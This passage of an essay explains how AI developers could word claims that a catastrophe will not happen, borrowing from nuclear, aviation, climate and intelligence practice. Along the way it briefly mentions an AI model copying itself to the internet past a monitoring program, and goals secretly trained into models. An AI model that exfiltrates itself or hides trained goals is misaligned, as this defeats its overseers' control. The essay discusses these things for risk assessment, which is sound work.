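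The companies also have an interest in finding the risks low. Anthropic used its low ratings in February to argue that its continued development of AI was worth the risk, and OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Some of the companies' statements are more credible because they went against that interest. OpenAI lost time because of what it said, and Anthropic raised its misalignment rating even though it thought it could have defended the old one.

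Outside reviews help, but the companies set the terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Reviews also take time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that the August report covers events only up to July 15, a gap he would have accepted a year earlier but considers long at the present pace.

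For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it couldn't discuss. Readers can update on METR's judgment, but they can't work out the likelihood ratios themselves.

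## How to word a claim of impossibility

Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have had to tell regulators for decades that a disaster won't happen, as AI developers now do. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have had to report very unlikely outcomes without calling them impossible. Each field has written rules for wording such claims, and AI developers can borrow some of them.

### Practical elimination in nuclear power

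Some reactor accidents would release so much radioactive material, or release it so early, that nobody could protect the public in time. The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires designers to "practically eliminate" these accidents. They can do this by showing either that an accident is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

The IAEA prefers a proof of physical impossibility but accepts one only in very specific cases. The proof must rest on the laws of nature and the reactor's inherent characteristics, not on equipment that has to activate or anything an operator does. A valve that would close in time therefore can't make an accident physically impossible, however reliable it is.

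For every other accident, designers must rely mainly on engineering analysis, with probabilities as support. They have to look for dangerous sequences of events by working both from the phenomena that could break the containment and from the failures that could lead to a severe accident. They can't leave a sequence off the list just because it seems unlikely, and if they have a target for the frequency of large releases, the combined frequency of all the sequences must meet it. Meeting a numerical target isn't a reason to stop adding reasonable protections. New plants typically aim for core damage less than once in 100,000 years of operation per reactor, but designers must still plan for a melted core. The plant also needs an emergency plan, so calling an accident "practically eliminated" doesn't mean treating its probability as zero.

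The IAEA's distinction applies to AI. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't copy itself to the internet. If the model's computer has no network hardware, the claim rests mostly on a physical barrier, although someone could still carry a copy out on a disk. If the computer has a connection and a monitoring program would block the transfer, the developer can claim only that a transfer is extremely unlikely. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests went wrong in this way when a configuration mistake connected models to the internet during what was supposed to be a simulation.

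### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as not expected to happen during the entire operating life of all airplanes of a given type, with an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at about one in ten million for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for a "major" one, which might injure passengers.

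The verbal and numerical definitions roughly agree. If 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 60 million hours in total. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would happen 0.06 times on average, so there is about a 94% chance that it never happens.

But this limit applies to each kind of failure separately. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* derives it from a requirement that each kind cause less than a hundredth of an accident per 10 million flight hours. An airplane with 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, all at the limit, would have one accident from them every 10 million hours, or six over the life of the fleet. That rate would still meet the objective of one fatal accident per million hours that the International Federation of Airworthiness describes, but readers might not expect six accidents from failures that are all called "extremely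 improbable".

The FAA generally doesn't accept a calculated probability as sufficient evidence, because the calculations are too uncertain. Engineers must also assume that any single component will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that its failure wouldn't be catastrophic. For some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lights, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability. Evacuations vary so much that it couldn't define scenarios for calculating how likely the slides and lights are to fail when people need them.

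### Keeping probability and confidence apart

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has one scale for how likely an outcome is and another for how well the evidence supports a finding. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define the likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). The second scale, confidence, has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on the evidence and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to interpret a confidence level as a probability.

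US intelligence agencies learned to explain their confidence after their flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which, according to the National Intelligence University, used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty. Under the current rules, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could easily confuse the two in a sentence such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". Analysts must also state the assumptions behind their argument and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their judgment.

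| Field | Term for the least likely outcomes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Practically eliminated | Physically impossible, or extremely unlikely with high confidence |
| Aviation | Extremely improbable | About one in a billion or less per flight hour |
| Climate science | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| US intelligence | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |

The intelligence scale runs from 1% to 99%, so analysts who use it never call anything impossible or certain. But neither it nor the climate scale is fine enough for the worst AI risks. The climate scale's "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in 200 and one in a billion, and the intelligence scale has no term for either. People can also use defined terms inconsistently. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, cites criticism that IPCC authors have applied their scales inconsistently and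 that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

### What AI developers can borrow

An AI developer could adopt the FAA's single-failure rule without any failure data. For each safeguard, such as the misuse filter, the monitoring program or the employee who reads the alerts, it would assume that the safeguard fails and show that the failure wouldn't lead to a catastrophe. It could also add up the risk from every route to the same harm, as the IAEA does, and state probability and confidence separately, as intelligence analysts do.

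The figure of one in a billion is harder to apply to AI. Aircraft makers know how often pumps and valves fail because airlines have run them for millions of hours, and a new airplane uses many similar parts. A new AI model may behave differently from its predecessor, and attackers search for the conditions in which its safeguards fail. By the 3/n rule, a developer relying on tests alone would need about three billion independent sessions without a harmful failure to show that such failures happen in fewer than one in a billion sessions. The developer might have to repeat the tests for the next model.

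Even in aviation, failure rates aren't enough for complex electronics and software, so the FAA also looks at how engineers specified, built and checked them. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. They criticize AI safety cases that rest mostly on finding nothing wrong with a finished model.

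### The parts of a well-worded claim

A claim that a model won't cause some harm should have eight parts.

| Part | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An event that someone could measure | People argue afterward about whether it happened |
| System | The model's version, tools, access and safeguards | Readers apply the claim to a more powerful setup |
| Period | A start date and an end date | Nobody can score the claim |
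| Sense of "cannot" | Logic, physics, known methods or failed tests | Readers mistake a failed test for a law of nature |
| Probability | An upper bound and how the author got it | Readers make up their own number |
| Confidence | How likely the bound is to be correct | Readers treat the bound as certain |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the bound to hold | Nobody notices when an assumption fails |
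| Withdrawal | An observation that would end the claim | No evidence counts against the claim |

The observation that would end the claim should be likely if the claim is false, unlikely if it is true, and possible to make before anyone gets hurt. "We will withdraw this claim if a catastrophe occurs" does not meet the third condition. Ada could not honestly name any observation that would end her claim.

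Claims proved by logic, such as Turing's theorem, don't need this treatment. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly let authors state findings as facts when the evidence is overwhelming.

### Rewriting "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks"

The cyber safety case template contains the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". A developer might reword it as follows for an imaginary Model M. All the numbers are illustrative.

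> From January 1 to June 30, 2027, there is at most a 1 in 200 chance that anyone uses Model M to carry out a new kind of cyberattack that does more than $100 million in damage. A kind of attack is new if it isn't in the public catalog of attack techniques dated December 1, 2026. Model M means version 3, running on the developer's servers, with tools for running code but no internet access, and with its misuse filters on. The developer is 80% confident in this bound. It claims only that its testers couldn't produce such an attack using the methods known in December 2026, not that one is impossible. The bound assumes that nobody steals the model and that no attacker has much better scaffolding than the testers had. The developer will withdraw this claim and take the model offline within a day if anyone gets Model M to invent a new kind of attack in a test, or if a copy of the model leaves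 the developer's servers.

The developer should also show where the 1 in 200 came from. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 10 chance that the model has the ability and the tests missed it. If so, there is a 1 in 5 chance that an attacker gets past the filters and uses the ability within six months. If that happens, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the damage exceeds $100 million before the developer takes the model offline. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200. All three estimates are guesses, but a reader who thinks 1 in 5 is too low can change it and recalculate.

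The developer's monitoring and shutdown plan couldn't support a claim of no risk, but it is evidence for the reworded claim, because a faster shutdown lowers the chance of damage above $100 million.

Since the developer is only 80% confident in the bound, a reader who wants a single probability has to allow for the other 20%. Suppose the probability would be 1 in 20 if the bound is wrong, which is what the estimates give if the model definitely has the ability. The overall probability is then at most

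0.8 × 1/200 + 0.2 × 1/20 = 0.014

or about 1 in 70. This is the same calculation that Ord and colleagues used for flawed arguments, and it shows why a bound without a confidence level can mislead. A board that saw only "1 in 200" would think the risk was about a third of what the developer's own figures imply.

### Rewriting "no AI can be made safe"

The claim that no AI can be made safe is unclear, because it may mean only that nobody can guarantee safety. An author who means something more worrying could write this, again with illustrative numbers:

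> There is at most a 1 in 10 chance that, by the end of 2031, any developer will convince independent reviewers that an AI able to run a research laboratory without supervision has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing more than 1,000 people. The author is 70% confident in this bound. Nobody knows how to demonstrate such a low risk today, though no theorem rules it out. The author assumes that developers keep training neural networks whose workings they can't fully explain, and that they don't pause for several years to work on the problem. The author will withdraw this claim if, in at least 99 of 100 trials, researchers can find goals that another team has secretly trained into large models.

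This claim is only about whether anyone can show that an AI is safe, so an author who expects a disaster has to make a second claim. For example, the author might say that if a developer runs such a system for ten years without convincing the reviewers, there is at least a 1 in 5 chance that it kills more than 1,000 people. The second claim needs a lower bound because its point is that the risk is high. Many people might accept the first claim and reject the second, and the original sentence didn't let them say so.

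The rewording also affects what people should do. If research on making AI safe had no chance of success, it would be worth funding only for its side benefits. But if it has a 10% chance of success by 2031, and more money could raise that to 15%, it could be an excellent investment.

### Ignoring a risk without calling it impossible

A developer can put a very low probability on an outcome and decide not to spend time or money on it without believing that it's impossible. But philosophers disagree about whether people should ignore a risk just because its probability is low, however bad the outcome would be.

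The standard test case is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which comes from a blog post by Yudkowsky, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. Suppose the victim thinks there is a one in 10^15 chance that the mugger can and will do this, and the mugger threatens 10^18 people. Refusing would lead to 1,000 deaths on average, so someone who always maximizes expected value should pay.

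The victim could reply that bigger threats are less believable. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Pascal says he would be much less likely to get back 20,000 livres than a smaller sum. This reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the threat grows. Yudkowsky's original post, *Pascal's Mugging*, was about an AI that did such calculations. A person would laugh at the mugger, but tiny differences between tiny probabilities could determine everything the AI did.

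The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when they make decisions, whatever is at stake. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post, suggests that this is because very small probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, which may be that results average out. Someone who takes thousands of bets with a one in six chance of winning will end up close to the average, but nobody lives long enough to average out a chance of one in 10^15. The post admits that the cutoff is still somewhat arbitrary.

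Rethink Priorities defends rounding small probabilities down to zero in some cases, but lists four objections to the practice, including that very unlikely events sometimes matter and that someone who treats every probability below a cutoff as zero can't choose between two risks that are both below it. If the cutoff is one in a million, that person has no reason to prefer a one in a billion chance of disaster to a one in two million chance, even if the safer option is free.

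The other two objections are that the cutoff is arbitrary, since it is hard to justify one in a million over one in two million, and that the result can depend on an arbitrary choice about how to divide up the risk. Suppose a company ignores anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year. Under this rule it can't ignore a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, but if it lists 20 separate ways the disaster could happen, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance, it will ignore them all. Ignored risks also add up across companies. If 1,000 developers each ignore an independent 1 in 10,000 risk, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the disasters happens.

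Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of handling tiny probabilities has a serious drawback. If each trade in a series multiplies a benefit by ten but lowers the chance of getting it by 1%, every trade looks good on its own, but after 2,000 of them the chance is down to about one in 540 million. Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every trade reckless, and someone who stops at some point timid, because she turns down an enormous gain to avoid a slightly lower chance. To be neither, she would have to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same choice comes up for harms, and a company that ignores risks below a cutoff is timid about harms, since a tiny change in probability can make a possible disaster go from mattering a great deal to not mattering at all.

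*Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* develops the idea that people may ignore outcomes that would be abnormal, meaning that they would need a special explanation, rather than outcomes below a probability cutoff. Winning a lottery is very improbable but needs no special explanation, since some ticket has to win. If brakes fail just after a mechanic has tested them, the failure does need one. By this standard, a developer shouldn't ignore the chance that better scaffolding brings out an ability its tests missed, because that has happened before and would need no special explanation.

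Most of the AI risks in this debate are far too probable to count as Pascal's muggings. Insurers routinely deal with risks like a 1 in 200 chance of a $100 million attack. An EA Forum post makes a similar comparison with voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but few people think that someone who votes because it might has fallen for a mugging.

A company that decides to ignore a risk should record the estimate and the decision in separate columns, so that it can add up the risks it is ignoring. It might write "below 1 in 100,000 per year" in one column and "no spending before the June 2027 review" in the other.

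### Making "cannot rule out" informative

Replacing "impossible" with "cannot rule out" is informative only if the author adds enough detail, because the phrase is true of almost everything. "We cannot rule out serious sea level rise", for example, is true but almost useless. The IPCC was more specific in its sixth assessment. It projected that if emissions are very high, sea level will likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100. It added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 meters, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough. It had low confidence in the higher figure and gave no probability for it. Someone who builds a sea wall can still use this statement, since it includes an amount, a date, an emissions scenario and the research that could change the assessment.

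### When nobody has enough data for a number

A more serious objection is that a made-up number looks like a measurement. A reader who sees "1 in 200" may assume that it came from counting cases. Mastrandrea and colleagues share this concern and tell IPCC authors not to give a probability when they know only a quantity's direction or rough size. They also warn that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not understanding how a system works. The FAA's treatment of escape slides is a precedent for requiring specific precautions instead of a probability.

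But a board that approves a release because the risk is "low" is still guessing at the probability, and nobody can check the guess. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Developers can limit false precision by giving a bound instead of a point estimate, rounding it and showing the guesses behind it. They can also have staff write down their estimates separately before discussing them, which Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. If the estimates range from one in ten to one in a million, the developer should publish the range.

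Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks a single probability is the wrong way to express most AI risk (*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, 2026). (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star.

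Lohn proposes describing each expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1. C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N, probability = C / (C + N)

In one study, a group concerned about AI gave a catastrophe a probability of 0.25, while a group of skeptics gave it 0.001. Lohn points out that both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.0005. The skeptics' N might have been 0.4995 and the concerned group's 0.0015, in which case they would have disagreed only about the evidence against a catastrophe. To find out, Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

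These questions help with impossibility claims because "we found no evidence of danger" and "we found evidence that there is no danger" are easy to confuse. The first means Belief is low, while a claim of impossibility requires a Plausibility of zero. The 1 in 200 for Model M could come from C = 0.005 and N = 0.995, with no ignorance. It could also come from C = 0.001 and N = 0.2, with ignorance making up the rest and a Plausibility of about 80%. A board should treat these two cases very differently, and in the second it should probably pay for more tests before the release.

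But the method's results can vary widely. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is about 4% under Dempster's rule, which removes the conflict between the experts and rescales what remains, and 3% under Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be putting numbers on things nobody can know.

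The choice of rule matters a lot in Ada's case. She is certain that the model can't do task T, so N = 1. Suppose each report of success has C = 0.9 and I = 0.1. Under Dempster's rule, she stays at N = 1 however many reports arrive, just as she did with Bayes' theorem. Under Yager's rule, the first report replaces most of her certainty with ignorance, and the second raises her Belief that the model can do T to 0.81. But if someone combines the two reports before showing them to her, her Belief stays at 0. The order of combining the same evidence shouldn't matter that much, so Lohn's two questions are more useful than the formulas for combining the answers. Developers can ask the questions and still state a probability.

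### Enforcing a claim that includes a probability

Regulators and courts might prefer absolute claims because one novel attack refutes "no risk of novel cyberattacks" but not "at most a 1 in 200 chance". After an attack, a company that had made the second claim could always say it was unlucky.

One attack would still be strong evidence against the company's bound. With the illustrative numbers for Model M, an attack is ten times as likely if the bound is wrong as if it is right, so it would lower confidence in the bound from 80% to about 29%. A regulator can also look at many claims together. If developers make 200 independent claims like this one and all the bounds are correct, a single failure would be unsurprising, but four or more would happen only about 2% of the time.

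Probabilistic standards can also be legally binding. US regulations require catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be extremely improbable, and the FAA can refuse to certify an airplane whose maker hasn't shown this. Lawmakers can also hold a company liable for any attack its model causes, whatever probability the company stated beforehand, so they can forbid an outcome without anyone having to claim it is impossible.

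The parts of the reworded claim that don't involve probability are the easiest to enforce. An inspector can check which version of Model M is running, whether it has internet access, whether the filters are on, and whether the developer took it offline within a day of a failed test. A developer that connects Model M to the internet is in breach the same day, whereas a claim of "no risk" gives the inspector nothing to check until an attack has caused damage.
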